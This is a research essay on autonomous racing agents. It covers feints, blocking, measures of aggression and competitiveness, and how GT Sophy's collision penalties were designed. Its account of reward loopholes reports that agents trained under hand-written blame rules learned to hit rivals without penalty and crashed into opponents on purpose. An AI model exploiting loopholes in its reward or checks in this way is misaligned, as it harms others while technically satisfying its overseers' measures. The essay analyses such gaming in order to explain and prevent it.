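
A feint is a better candidate for anticipation, because swerving the wrong way is useless unless the rival follows. Ögretmen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Planning Using Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Overtaking Maneuvers in Autonomous Racing*, obtained one from a simulated car on a straight track 15 metres wide. The car ahead held 50 metres a second and did nothing but block. Its steering followed a fixed rule. If the attacker is at sideways position n and the blocker at m, the blocker aims to shift sideways by

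Δ = (n − m) + k(ṅ − ṁ), with k = 1 second,

where the dots mark sideways speeds. It therefore heads for where the attacker will be in about a second if neither changes its sideways speed. It turns towards that point at an angle of arctan(Δ/s), where s is a distance that sets how sharply it blocks. If the attacker is directly behind and starts moving left at 3 metres a second, a blocker with s = 40 metres aims about 4 degrees to the left and one with s = 140 about 1 degree.

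Ögretmen and colleagues tuned six versions of a conventional planner, and none passed the sharpest blocker in more than 30% of attempts. The planner generated 800 candidate paths, predicted that the blocker would keep its heading or its position across the track, and chose the best-scoring path that was physically possible. The version that did best overall passed most of the milder blockers almost every time but never passed the sharpest. It pulled out at once, and the blocker moved across in time to stop it.

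The learned agent succeeded up to 92% of the time. It swerved to one side, drew the blocker after it, then cut back and passed on the other side. The reward had no term for swerving. It gave 10 points for a completed pass and subtracted 1 for a failure, with smaller amounts for closing speed and for sideways distance while the cars were level. Unlike the conventional planner's paths, the agent's could also end while the car was still moving sideways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning about a rival instead of predicting it.

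How well an agent passed unfamiliar blockers depended on which ones it had trained against. One agent trained against three of the six blocking styles, including the sharpest, and almost always passed the other three, which were all milder than the sharpest. A second agent trained against a single, moderate style. It also did well against unfamiliar blockers that were milder, but it succeeded much less often against the sharpest.

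The conventional planner could usually pass the milder blockers even with a poor forecast, so doing well against them is little evidence that an agent anticipates its rival's moves. The feint was needed against the sharpest blocker, and the only agent that reliably beat that blocker had practised against it. Ögretmen and colleagues warn that success may drop against a car that doesn't follow their blocking rule.

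The feint was deception in the sense that a footballer's dummy is. The swerve drew a response that helped the agent and harmed the blocker, and it worked because the agent then did something else. Deception in the fuller sense means causing a false belief, and this blocker had no beliefs. It used a formula to turn the attacker's sideways speed into a steering angle, and the agent learned the formula's effects during training, much as it learned the effects of its own steering. This learned regularity is enough to explain everything in the experiment. Showing deception in the fuller sense would require a rival that can stop falling for the feint, and an agent that notices this and stops trying it.

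In earlier work on simulated cars, *A Hierarchical Approach for Strategic Motion Planning in Autonomous Racing*, Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a policy to overtake slower cars and block faster ones, and explicitly assumed that the opponents' policies were fixed. A fixed opponent is part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can look for a best response to it, and Reiter and colleagues say they do not treat the interaction as a game. The feint was also a response to a fixed opponent. It meets half of the definition of strategic reasoning, because the agent's action depends on what the rival will do, but the rival was not working out what the agent would do.

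### Holding back a faster car

The same question applies to defending. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Guided Model Predictive Control for Preventing Overtakes in Autonomous Racing*, Xi, Liao and Ersal (2026) gave a simulated car a learned policy for keeping a faster car behind it. The policy places a few points on the track ahead, and model predictive control then steers towards them within the limits of the tyres. The attacker had more grip and planned its path using a one-second preview of the defender's predicted motion.

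They tested the car on a copy of a Californian circuit that it had not seen in training. In the first four of nine segments, the controller held the attacker off without the learned points because its normal line blocked the way through. In the other five, it held its place for an average of 8.8 seconds without the learned points and 14.6 seconds with them. In one of these segments, the attacker passed after 7.6 seconds when the controller lacked the learned points, but could not pass during the 20-second run when it had them. In the last segment, however, the controller lost its place sooner with the learned points, after 6.3 seconds instead of 8.8. Xi and colleagues suggest that the attacker had a way through there whatever the defender did.

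The defending car succeeded by slowing before the corner and holding the inside, so the attacker had to slow as well and could not use its extra grip. Part of this apparently clever tactic came from how an optimiser handled an impossible target. The policy sometimes placed its target points side by side across the track, where no car could drive through them in turn, and the controller got as close as it could by slowing down and moving sideways.

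Slowing down early helps the defending car only if it holds up the car behind, so the defence probably rests on a learned expectation about the attacker. Xi and colleagues compared this defence only with a controller that had no defensive tactics. A car that always slowed and took the inside, whether or not anyone was behind, would be a useful comparison, since ignoring the rival worked well for the leader in the miniature-car races.

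Werner and colleagues raced two teams of two real one-tenth-scale cars, with agents rewarded mainly for the finishing position of their team's better car. In one race, a car sacrificed its own chances by dropping back to hold up both opponents while its teammate drove away. This makes sense only because of its effect on the cars behind. However, the same agents also responded to rivals when the cars were unlikely to affect each other, and sometimes swung well off the racing line as a result. This was more pronounced on the real cars, where delays and modelling errors added to it. An agent can therefore depend too much on its rivals, and the drone that crashed while leading may be another example.

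### How many seconds ahead?

GT Sophy is the strongest learned racing agent whose limitations have been published. In simulated races, it overtook in corners in several ways, used the slipstream, moved to spoil the slipstream for a car behind, and blocked. At one corner in the July 2021 match, two human drivers protected the inside, but two GT Sophy cars passed them both on different lines. Wurman and colleagues nevertheless describe the agent as "lacking strategic savvy". They distinguish tactics from strategy, which they take to mean modelling opponents and deciding when and how to try a pass. They claim notable progress only in tactics.

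"Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning" gives two examples of GT Sophy's weakness in strategy. The agent tends to pass too early on a straight. It also tries to pass an opponent that is about to serve a penalty, which in the game means slowing to 100 km/h in a marked zone, whereas a strategic driver may wait and pass easily once the opponent slows down.

The training set-up accounts for much of this. The inputs that Wurman and colleagues list for nearby cars do not include pending penalties, so an agent could not know to wait for one. Training also used a discount factor of 0.9896 for each tenth of a second, so a reward 6.6 seconds away counted half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 30 seconds away counted about 4% as much.

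The same number also matters for the hasty passes. Suppose the agent can either pass now and lose the place t seconds later, or wait t seconds and pass for good. If g is the weight of a reward t seconds away, and only the reward for gaining or losing ground counts, passing now is worth 1 − g and waiting is worth g. Waiting is better only if g is more than a half, so t must be less than 6.6 seconds. A car at 300 km/h covers about 550 metres in that time. Training may therefore have rewarded short-lived passes on a long straight, but on a short straight the agent should have learned to wait. This rough calculation leaves out the progress reward, but it shows that a tactic can look short-sighted and still maximise the reward the agent was trained on.

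GT Sophy's behaviour around blind spots also suggests that its knowledge of opponents came from the ones it had trained with. Human players have to check their mirrors or look round, while the agent's inputs covered cars behind as precisely as cars in front. It never trained against an opponent with blind spots, and Wurman and colleagues say it did not deliberately exploit those of human players.

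It is well established, on real small cars and drones as well as in simulation, that racing agents' actions depend on where a rival is and how it is moving. The evidence that their actions also depend on how a rival will respond is good for the feint, where the agent planned paths 2.5 seconds long, and weaker for the defensive experiments, where the simulated car planned three seconds ahead and the team cars chose a new goal every two seconds. None of this evidence shows agents looking far enough ahead to account for a penalty that a rival will serve half a lap later.

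These agents also receive no record of what a particular rival did earlier in the race, so none could learn during a race that a driver always covers the inside. The simulated robot built by Ji and colleagues came closer to this because it kept a running estimate of the attacker's level. It was a far simpler racer than GT Sophy, but its choices depended on its rival's recent behaviour as well as its rival's position.

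## What aggression and competitiveness mean in a machine

An agent that anticipates its rival's moves can use this ability to keep clear of the rival or to force it off its racing line. Spectators would probably call only the second aggressive. Researchers use the word in several senses, and a car can be aggressive in one and mild in another.

### Four uses of "aggressive"

Sometimes "aggressive" means driving near the limit of grip, which needs no rival. *Driving Context-guided Model Predictive Planning and Control for Autonomous Car Racing* (Raji, Sacco and colleagues, 2026) describes software for Unimore's full-size A2RL car that switches between sets of cost weights. The normal set prioritises following the path closely and "aggressiveness", to improve lap time. When a rival comes within a set distance, the software switches to an overtaking set that makes the steering gentler. In a simulated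 manoeuvre on a straight, the switch cut the peak steering rate from 0.11 to 0.036 radians a second. Raji and colleagues call the result less aggressive, so in their terms the car is less aggressive when it overtakes than when it drives alone. Pasumarti and colleagues similarly call their drone's flight more aggressive against a rival that was still racing, when it flew faster, than against one that had crashed.

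Aggression can also mean accepting small gaps. In *Threading the Needle*, Suresh Babu and Behl (2022) raced real one-tenth-scale cars and looked for a trade-off between "aggressive overtaking maneuvers" and the risk of hitting the opponent. Their program completed 39.5% of its overtakes, compared with 1.7% for a purely reactive program, but these success rates don't measure how small a gap the car accepted.

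In a third use, an aggressive car is one that refuses to yield. Pustilnik, Loquercio and Borrelli (2025), in *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing*, gave this a number. Their two simulated cars must stay 0.4 metres apart, and either could make the room. In effect, car i minimises

Jᵢ + aᵢσg,

where Jᵢ is its ordinary cost, g measures how far the two paths break the required distance, σ is a price that the solver finds, and aᵢ sets how much of that price car i pays. Solvers normally give both cars the same aᵢ. Pustilnik and colleagues set a₁ = 1 and a₂ = α, and the second car becomes more aggressive as α falls. On a bend, a low α has the second car cutting to the inside while the first goes wide, and a high α reverses this. Every value of α gives a valid equilibrium, so the mathematics alone does not settle who yields.

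Pustilnik and colleagues then ran two-second races from 100 random starting positions, with a slightly faster car behind. The faster car overtook in 43% of races when it planned with α = 1 and in 54% when it planned with α = 0.05. They conclude that a more aggressive strategy clearly raises the chance of winning, but with so few races, the 11-percentage-point gap could be partly luck.

Finally, aggression can mean harming the rival's race. In *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames*, Rowold, Langmann and colleagues (2024) tested a planner on a simulated straight. Each car's objective function includes a weight on its rival's progress. A larger weight gives the leading car more reason to slow the follower, and the researchers count this as greater aggressiveness.

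Rowold and colleagues got a similar effect by raising the follower's penalty for a collision and leaving the leader's objective unchanged. In one pairing, the leader used the game planner and the follower planned as if the leader would hold its speed and direction. With equal penalties, the follower took 8.81 seconds on average to get past and 20 metres clear. When its penalty was ten times the leader's, it took 14.42 seconds, and collisions rose from 0.39% to 6.72% of 260 runs. The leader's planner had access to the larger penalty, so it could plan on the follower giving way. Aggressiveness in this experiment depended on the pair of cars, though an observer watching only the leader could easily have mistaken it for a fixed trait.

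### Separating the terms

These uses mix the risk an agent accepts, the risk it puts on others and the result it seeks. A separate word for each is useful, as is a fourth for an agent insisting on its rights.

*Risk-taking* is accepting a higher chance of a crash in return for a possible gain. A car alone on the track takes risks when it brakes as late as it can to set a fast lap, but it has no rival to endanger.

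*Assertiveness* is holding a position or line that the rules entitle the agent to. A defender that moves to the inside well before a corner and stays there at a safe speed is assertive. It can do this without taking much risk or imposing much on other cars.

*Aggression* means imposing a risk of collision or loss of control on a rival to gain or keep a place. It does not require a hostile motive. An agent can be aggressive at little risk to itself if it can rely on the rival to swerve.

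An agent's *competitiveness* is how much of its own result it will give up to do better relative to a rival. A car that slows gently on a wide straight to hold up the car behind may be very competitive without endangering anyone.

Evidence from human drivers gives some support for separating competitiveness from danger. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) compared competitive and cooperative left turns across the path of another vehicle. It found no significant difference in the time between one vehicle leaving the point where their paths crossed and the other reaching it, although the competitive drivers used up some of the safety margin on the way. The lack of a significant difference counts against treating competitive drivers as dangerous by definition, but it does not prove that the turns were equally safe.

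### Does aggression need a motive?

Most psychologists would reject the definition of aggression given above because it leaves out intent. Anderson and Bushman (2002), in *Human Aggression*, define aggression as behaviour towards another individual with the immediate intent to cause harm, which excludes accidental harm. The aggressor must also believe that the behaviour will harm the target and that the target wants to avoid it.

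Psychologists have traditionally separated *hostile* aggression, which is angry, unplanned and aimed at harm, from *instrumental* aggression, which is a planned means to something else. Anderson and Bushman treat both as intending harm and distinguish them by their ultimate goal. A robber, for example, means to harm the victim but ultimately wants the money. By analogy, a driver who rams a rival to take its position commits instrumental aggression, while one who does it out of anger at an earlier block commits the hostile kind.

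There are serious objections to calling a racing policy aggressive. Nobody has shown that such a policy has beliefs about harm or about what its rival wants. *Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation for the Modulation of Aggressive Behavior*, a review of experiments on people, treats intention as crucial for telling aggression from accidents. If intention is ignored, a deliberate shove and a collision caused by a late sensor reading may look the same. The word also misleads listeners. An encyclopedia entry, *Aggression*, points out that coaches who ask for more aggressive play usually want their players to be more assertive and seldom want them to hurt anyone. A spectator who hears a car called aggressive may wrongly imagine that it is hostile.

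However, scientists use "aggression" more loosely than the standard definition suggests. *Epilepsy, Antiepileptic Drugs, and Aggression* cites a proposal under which instrumental aggression may involve neither anger nor an intent to harm. Researchers also apply the word to animals. *Prenatal Cocaine Disrupts Serotonin Signaling-Dependent Behaviors* likens offensive behaviour in rodents to instrumental aggression in people because it serves mainly to obtain resources, a comparison based on what the behaviour achieves. On the track, a move also poses the same danger to the rival whatever produced it.

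The word "aggression" seems worth keeping for machines, provided that an experimenter can test whether an agent imposes a risk "in order to gain or keep a place". One way is to recreate the situation with no place at stake, for example by putting the rival a lap behind and making sure the agent receives that information. If the agent no longer imposes the risk, it was doing so for the place. If it still does, it may simply be clumsy.

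A counterpart to hostile aggression would be an agent rewarded for harm itself. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained one in simulated highway driving to test and improve other driving agents. The agent received 1 point if only the other car crashed, 0.5 if both crashed, −1 if only its own car crashed and 0 otherwise, so it earned more from crashing both cars than from driving safely. GT Sophy and the racing drones received no such reward. A rival's crash could help them only by making it easier to gain ground or stay in front.

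### A formula for competitiveness

Competitiveness is easier to express in numbers. Let sᵢ be an agent's own result, such as its distance covered by the end of the race, and sⱼ its rival's. Suppose the agent acts to maximise

Uᵢ = sᵢ − λsⱼ.

If λ = 0, the agent optimizes only its own result, and the rival matters only as an obstacle. If λ = 1, the agent optimizes only the gap between its result and the rival's, and the game is zero-sum if both agents have λ = 1. An agent with a negative λ is better off when the rival does well.

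The behavioural test is whether the agent will slow itself to slow its rival more. Suppose the agent loses a metres by blocking and the rival loses b metres. The agent's score changes by λb − a, so it should block when λ is greater than a/b. In the miniature-car example from Liniger and Lygeros, the leader lost 0.03 metres by taking the curved path and the follower lost 0.09, so under this formula the leader should block if its λ is above one-third. An experimenter could gradually increase the distance the agent loses by blocking until it stops, then estimate its λ from the value of a/b at that point.

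Psychologists use a similar scale, *social value orientation*, to measure how much weight a person gives to someone else's outcome. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) uses it to define the players' costs in two-player games. In a model of road driving, *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) gives an egoistic driver weights of 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other's, a prosocial driver ½ and ½, and a competitive driver ½ and −½. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the prosocial driver has λ = −1, the competitive driver has λ = 1, and the egoistic driver has λ = 0, which means it is not competitive.

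Some racing agents go beyond λ = 1. The blocking robot built by Ji and colleagues received the negative of its attacker's reward. Leaving out the term for the sideways gap between them, and writing d for the defender and a for the attacker, that is

−sₐ − ½(sₐ − s_d) = ½s_d − 1½sₐ,

which gives λ = 3. This robot would give up nearly three metres of its own progress to cost its rival one. That suits a test of blocking, but in a race against several cars it would often be a poor way to get a good result.

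A reward based on position also builds in this preference. If an agent earns a bonus for being ahead, the bonus depends only on whether sᵢ − sⱼ is positive, so a metre taken from the rival is worth as much as a metre gained. The agent behaves as if λ = 1 while the lead is in doubt. Once the lead is safe, it gains nothing from slowing the rival further. Pasumarti and colleagues' drones earned more for being in front at each gate and at the end of the lap, so a block that saved the lead could increase a drone's reward even if it lost some time.

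GT Sophy's reward falls in between. It combined the agent's own progress with ground gained on nearby cars. If the second part has weight k and there is one rival nearby, the reward for a short step is

Δsᵢ + k(Δsᵢ − Δsⱼ) = (1 + k)Δsᵢ − kΔsⱼ,

so λ = k/(1 + k), which is always below 1. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses a similar term for passing and being passed in its own Gran Turismo experiments.

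The test can mislead because a car with λ = 0 may still block to avoid being held up behind its rival. *Model Predictive Control Strategies for Electric Endurance Race Cars* (2024) weighs the time lost by blocking against the time saved if the block succeeds, and it warns that a failed block wastes energy. A car can make this calculation without valuing its rival's loss. The test is therefore most reliable just before the finish, where being passed no longer slows the car.

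The formula also confirms that competitiveness differs from refusal to yield. In Pustilnik and colleagues' study, each car tried to maximise its own progress minus its rival's, with a small penalty for effort. Both cars had λ = 1 at every value of α, so they were equally competitive whichever one cut into the corner.

### What the usual measures miss

Researchers cannot observe imposed risk directly, so they count or time things that tend to occur with it. Each of the usual measures can rank two agents in the wrong order.

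| Measure | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Collisions per race | An agent whose rivals always swerve in time has none |
| At-fault collisions | The count depends on the rule for blame and leaves out dangerous moves that end without contact |
| Minimum gap | Two cars running side by side at the same speed score worse than one that cuts across another from further away |
| Time to collision (gap divided by closing speed) | It is infinite for a car just behind another at the same speed |
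| Space left for the rival | A small space may be all that the rules require, and a rival may have ample space but no time to use it |
| Places gained per contact | It rises when rivals are slow or timid, and has no value when there is no contact |

Counting collisions also treats a light touch and a heavy impact alike. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* records the speed of the agent's car towards the opponent at impact, which measures severity but not blame. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses the total time a car spends in contact with others as a stand-in for poor sportsmanship, so long, gentle contact counts as worse than a short, hard hit. It took its limit from the worst of five GT Sophy training runs and gave last place to any agent that exceeded it. The paper also notes that developers typically rely on expert human judges to assess sportsmanship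 in agents meant for release.

Reiter and colleagues write that in the Roborace and F1TENTH competitions, the following car is mainly responsible for avoiding a crash, but the leader must not provoke one. They knew of no rigorous rule for what duelling cars may do, so two researchers could watch the same crash and blame different cars.

Some studies treat a small gap between cars as a fault, and others treat it as an achievement. *ARGOS* (2024), which raced two simulated full-size cars at Indianapolis, required a safety distance and checked whether each pass and block respected it. Li and colleagues present sustained wheel-to-wheel running as a strength of their planner. A high number of passes doesn't indicate aggression either. In *Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control* (2026), the simulated car tended to tighten its own safety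 limits as it got closer to a rival, and each rival it passed went back in front, so it could pass the same rival repeatedly.

A measure closer to the definition would compare two probabilities:

P(rival crashes, given what the agent did) − P(rival crashes, given what the agent would have done with no place at stake).

In a simulator, an experimenter could estimate both by replaying the same moment many times with small variations. The estimates would still depend on how the simulated rival reacts, as the results of Rowold and colleagues suggest they should. In a real race, each moment happens only once, which makes collisions hard to classify.

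### Imola, a drone and an inside line

The collision at Imola in September 2026 shows that a crash may reveal little about a machine's aggression. According to WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, PoliMOVE's car had stayed within a second of Unimore's from the start, and hit it from behind when a technical failure abruptly slowed Unimore's car.

A collision count records one crash for each car. Under the principle that the follower must avoid a crash, PoliMOVE bears most of the blame. Time to collision would have given little warning, because the two cars had been running at about the same speed. At PoliMOVE's top speed of 252.3 km/h, a gap of one second is 70 metres. If two cars can brake equally hard, the follower needs only the distance it travels before it starts braking, so 70 metres should normally be enough. Perhaps the gap was much smaller, the software recognised the failure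 late, or the leader slowed more sharply than a car can under braking. Neither WAM nor Al Zaabi gives the gap or the speeds at that moment.

WAM's statement that PoliMOVE "could not avoid" the other car is therefore hard to check. Neither account mentions a lunge or a late move. Following closely exposed both cars to some risk, but a car has to get close to pass. The crash is best described as the result of risk-taking, and it is not evidence that PoliMOVE's software was aggressive.

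The real drone race described by Pasumarti and colleagues is nearly the opposite case, because one drone could harm the other without touching it. The drone with a very small lead took a wide path into a gate and forced its rival to the outside, where the rival hit the frame. A count of contacts between the drones could miss this block, even though it ended in a crash, but a measure of the space left for the rival would have detected it.

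Whether the block was aggressive depends on why the leader went wide. The reward gave it two reasons to block. A block protects the lead, and it can also make the rival crash, after which the leader gets every remaining bonus for being in front as long as it keeps flying. The reward therefore made a rival's crash valuable without rewarding it directly. Pasumarti and colleagues also show a flight against a crashed opponent, in which the drone followed a safer path. That fits the explanation that the rival's presence changed the flight, but a drone may also fly wide because it is going faster. To help tell these two explanations apart, researchers could repeat the approach with the rival moved to where a wide path could not obstruct it.

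A car that lawfully holds the inside line may still cause a crash. Suppose it takes the inside early and leaves the room the rules require, and the attacker tries the outside too fast and spins. The defender's choice was part of the cause, since the attacker would have used the inside if it had been free. But the attacker could have braked and took the risk instead, so the defender was assertive rather than aggressive. *Social Hostility in Soccer and Beyond* makes a similar distinction for people, arguing that limiting someone's choices is not in itself aggression because it does no immediate harm.

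Whether a block is aggressive can depend on its timing. Every block relies to some extent on the rival trying to avoid a crash, and Spica and colleagues say that their planner exploits the collision constraint. If the defender waits until the attacker can no longer brake and then moves across, it imposes a serious risk to keep its place. That is aggressive even where the rules allow it. Rules on blocking vary, and they can change how a defender drives. In the simulated races of *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (2025), a defender that took account of a ban on blocking twice stayed on its side of the track and let the attacker pass, whereas without the ban it moved across to block. A block that breaks the rules can still be harmless if the rival has plenty of time to respond.

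## Fault, fair play and the design of penalties

Nobody can train an agent simply to obey the rules of racing, because the rules rely on human judgement where they matter most. Drivers and stewards accept a small amount of unintentional contact between cars. The rules describe when contact deserves a penalty, but Wurman and colleagues call them ambiguous and note that stewards consider a lot of context, including how the contact affects the cars in the next few moments. For example, a bump that has no effect on a straight may make a car lose control in a corner.

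Fair defending is just as hard to define. *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* describes two widely enforced rules for the driver in front. Under the *one-motion rule*, a defender may move across only once to block. Under the *enough-space rule*, a defender must leave room for an attacker passing along the edge of the track, and may not cut in and force the attacker to brake hard or crash. Peter Wurman, who led the GT Sophy project, adds in Digital Trends' *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer* that a driver can't block a legitimate passing opportunity. Someone still has to decide which opportunities are legitimate and how much space is enough.

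A driver can also be blamed for a collision that began with another driver's mistake, such as when they run into the back of a car that braked too early. Wurman and colleagues point out that this doesn't happen in chess or Go, where a player is never penalized for an opponent's poor move.

The game gave GT Sophy much less information than a steward has. One input was a flag that switched on when GT Sophy touched another car, but the flag did not indicate who was at fault or whether the contact deserved a penalty. According to Sony AI, the researchers also had neither a precise set of rules nor a dataset from which an agent could learn them.

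In Nature's *Peer Review File*, one of the paper's referees doubted that this was a special difficulty, suggesting that by etiquette the researchers just meant that certain collisions were not allowed. The researchers replied that some collisions are allowed, that the criteria depend on context, and that "unsportsmanlike" has no precise definition, so they had relied on proxy measures and the impressions of very good drivers. Their reply is convincing about racing, but the referee had a point about the agent, because its reward function penalized its treatment of other cars only when they made contact.

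### From timid to aggressive and back

Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the researchers first gave the agent the same penalty for every collision, whoever caused it. Agents trained this way raced some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital and proved too cautious, sometimes braking as a rival came past or giving way when one approached. Keeping away from other cars was a sensible way to avoid the penalty. To show the effect more clearly, the researchers trained an agent with a very large collision penalty. It pulled off to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove on alone.

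A rough calculation shows why the size of the penalty matters so much. Let G be what a completed pass is worth to the agent, C the penalty for contact, and p the chance of contact during the attempt. Leaving aside the risk of contact while following, the agent should try to pass when

G > pC.

If G = 10 and C = 50 (invented values), the agent should try to pass whenever the chance of contact is below 20%. If C rises to 500, the chance must be below 2%, and few passes against a good defender are that safe.

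The obvious remedy was to penalise the agent only for collisions it caused. The researchers considered training a classifier to identify which car was to blame, but they had too few labelled collisions. So they wrote rules by hand, using the data they had and conversations with stewards of esports races. They tried several versions, and under each one the agent learned to hit rivals without being penalised. Wurman and colleagues report that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive.

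Under a blame rule, p becomes the chance of contact that the rule penalizes. The agent can reduce p by driving more carefully or by switching to kinds of contact that the rule doesn't cover. If the rule always blamed the car behind, for example, an agent could move across the nose of a faster car, or brake in front of it, and receive no penalty for the crash. Training won't favor careful driving if these moves earn more reward.

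Just over a week before the July 2021 match (Wurman later put it at two weeks), the latest agents raced Polyphony Digital's drivers in a final test. The agents crashed into cars to push them out of the way and blocked too aggressively. The feedback was that they would be thrown out of the real event for poor sportsmanship. Sony AI later wrote that the agents were crashing into opponents "on purpose". The loopholes are enough to explain this behaviour, since hitting a rival could clear the road with little or no loss of reward.

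The researchers changed the penalties, trained new agents and tested them within the week. They again penalised every contact, but kept this penalty small and added larger ones for collisions that were more likely to be the agent's fault. The new agents were too cautious instead. In the review file published by Nature, the researchers describe the July agent as timid around other cars, and say that at the Sarthe circuit it once slowed down and moved over to let a human driver, Tomoaki Yamanaka, pass.

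Michael Spranger, then Sony AI's chief operating officer, told Digital Trends that the team lost because its agent was not aggressive enough. This was probably only part of the reason, since the researchers also told the referees that the agent started badly and struggled to catch a car 50 to 70 metres ahead.

The penalty for any contact stayed in place for October, when GT Sophy raced confidently and won. Sony AI credits better opponents in training and greater skill around other cars. In the inequality above, with the same invented values and the same penalty, an agent with a 30% chance of contact should stay behind, while one whose skill has reduced that chance to 5% should try to pass.

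Some of this skill came from better information about rival cars. An early version of the agent detected them with virtual rays that measured distance, but the rays left blind spots and did not directly show whether a car was slowing down. An agent that can't tell whether the car ahead is braking has to hang back to be safe. The researchers then tried dividing the space around the agent into cells, but the agent could see only the nearest car in each cell. They finally gave it a list of the cars ahead and a list of the cars behind. On most tracks, the lists covered 60 metres forwards and 20 metres back.

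Sony AI also examined a moment in the October match when GT Sophy was side by side with a rival on a straight. When the researchers moved GT Sophy closer to the rival, its network still favoured driving straight on, but the reward it predicted for steering into the rival dropped sharply. The early agents would probably have backed off.

### The terms of the reward

GT Sophy's reward at each step was a weighted sum of the terms in the table. The researchers tuned the weights by hand for each of the three tracks. A prime marks a value at the end of the step.

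| Term | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Course progress | l′ − l | l is the distance along the centre line in metres. The agent earns nothing while off course. |
| Off-course penalty | −(o′ − o)v′², or −(o′ − o)v′ at Sarthe | o is the total time off course and v the speed in km/h |
| Wall penalty | −(w′ − w)v′² | w is the total time touching a wall |
| Tyre-slip penalty | −Σₖ min(ρ′ₖ, 1)θ′ₖ | ρₖ and θₖ are the sizes of the slip ratio and slip angle of tyre k. Not used at Sarthe. |
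| Passing bonus | Σᵢ nᵢ(dᵢ − d′ᵢ) | dᵢ is the distance to rival i along the track, negative if the rival is behind. nᵢ is 1 if the rival is at most 20 metres behind or 40 metres ahead at the start or end of the step, and otherwise 0. |
| Any-collision penalty | −maxᵢ c′ᵢ | cᵢ is 1 if the agent is in a collision with rival i, and otherwise 0 |
| Rear-end penalty | −Σᵢ c′ᵢaᵢ‖V′ − V′ᵢ‖² | aᵢ is 1 if rival i is ahead, and otherwise 0. V and Vᵢ are the velocities of the two cars. |
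| Unsporting-collision penalty | −maxᵢ u′ᵢ | uᵢ is 1 for the collisions described below, and otherwise 0. Used only at Sarthe. |

The any-collision penalty is the same for a light touch and a heavy crash. The rear-end penalty grows with the square of the difference in velocity, so hitting the car ahead at a closing speed of 10 metres a second incurs four times the penalty of hitting it at 5.

At Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h, agents had particular trouble learning to avoid collisions, and raising the any-collision penalty made them very timid. The researchers therefore added the unsporting-collision penalty. It applied when the agent ran into the back or side of a rival on a straight. It also applied to any collision in a corner, unless a rival had hit the agent from behind.

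Several other details of the reward close loopholes. The matching penalty for lost ground stops the agent from repeatedly dropping back and passing the same car for more reward, and it also encourages the agent to defend its position. The researchers withheld the progress reward while the car was off the course, to discourage cutting corners. At Sarthe, they also switched off the passing bonus in the first and last chicanes (tight series of bends in alternating directions), which were easy to cut, and doubled the off-course penalty there.

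The formulas still leave gaps. If the agent brakes on a straight and the car behind runs into it, the agent receives only the small any-collision penalty. It also loses progress by braking, so it would rarely gain from this. More seriously, the agent can block a rival and force it to brake hard or leave the road without any penalty, as long as the cars don't touch. The testers had complained about blocking before the July match, but the final reward didn't penalize it directly.

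The penalties did not cover all bad conduct, so people had to judge the rest when they chose which version of GT Sophy to race. Training produced thousands of saved policies that differed slightly in skill and behaviour. The researchers first filtered them by lap time, collisions and time off course, then ran the remaining ones through a series of driving tests. A committee studied the scores and watched videos to pick the policies that seemed most competitive and best behaved. These raced one another, and the best of them raced Polyphony Digital's test drivers, whose opinions counted in the final choice. GT Sophy's good conduct therefore comes partly from selection by people who could recognise bad conduct without a formula for it.

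The start at Sarthe needed special treatment because eight cars accelerated from a standstill into a chicane, and with human drivers among them there was always some bumping. The researchers tried many versions of the reward. In the end they used one policy, which the test drivers found acceptable, for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one after that. In the October race, the GT Sophy car that started first still collided with a human driver in the chicane, slid off the course and fell to last place, before recovering to win.

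### What the penalties changed

Wurman and colleagues tested the collision penalties by training one version of the agent with only the any-collision penalty removed and another with all collision penalties removed. Teams of four then raced seven laps of Sarthe against four copies of the October agent, and each published result is the average of ten races. The eight finishing positions were worth 39 points in total, so a team score of 19.5 was a tie. The researchers also counted "questionable collisions", a rough indication of how often stewards might have given a penalty.

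The agents became notably more aggressive as the researchers removed penalties, and test drivers and stewards judged both altered versions much too unsportsmanlike. Removing only the small penalty for any contact was enough to make the agent unsportsmanlike, even with the larger penalties still in place, which supports Sony AI's view that the small penalty was closing loopholes. The stewards' opinion is stronger evidence than the count of questionable collisions, because that count is the researchers' own approximation of fault.

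The official matches provide a much smaller sample. In July, the stewards gave GT Sophy's team two collision infractions and one warning, and the human team one infraction. In October, the race at Sarthe had the most incidents. GT Sophy received two penalties there for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. Both teams also received several smaller penalties in that race for leaving the course, especially in the last chicane.

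The timid July agent was no cleaner than the confident October one by these counts, but each match had only three races, too few to show whether the agent's conduct improved. The counts suggest that it stayed within the range that stewards tolerate from expert human drivers, although it received slightly more contact penalties than the humans in both matches.

In the exhibition races, GT Sophy used all of the track and sometimes put two tyres on the grass, which was legal. Polyphony Digital later wanted a stricter standard for the version it sold to the public. Wurman told Digital Trends that the team made the agent stay between the lines more, because the studio wanted it to be a model of racing style.

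### Letting a language model write the reward

A newer approach automates most of this trial and error. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, researchers gave the language model GPT-4o a one-sentence goal of winning races while obeying the usual rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, and the system trained agents on five of them. GPT-4.1 then compared the agents in pairs using video and driving data. One of the researchers watched the best agent and wrote comments on its driving, which GPT-4o used in the next round.

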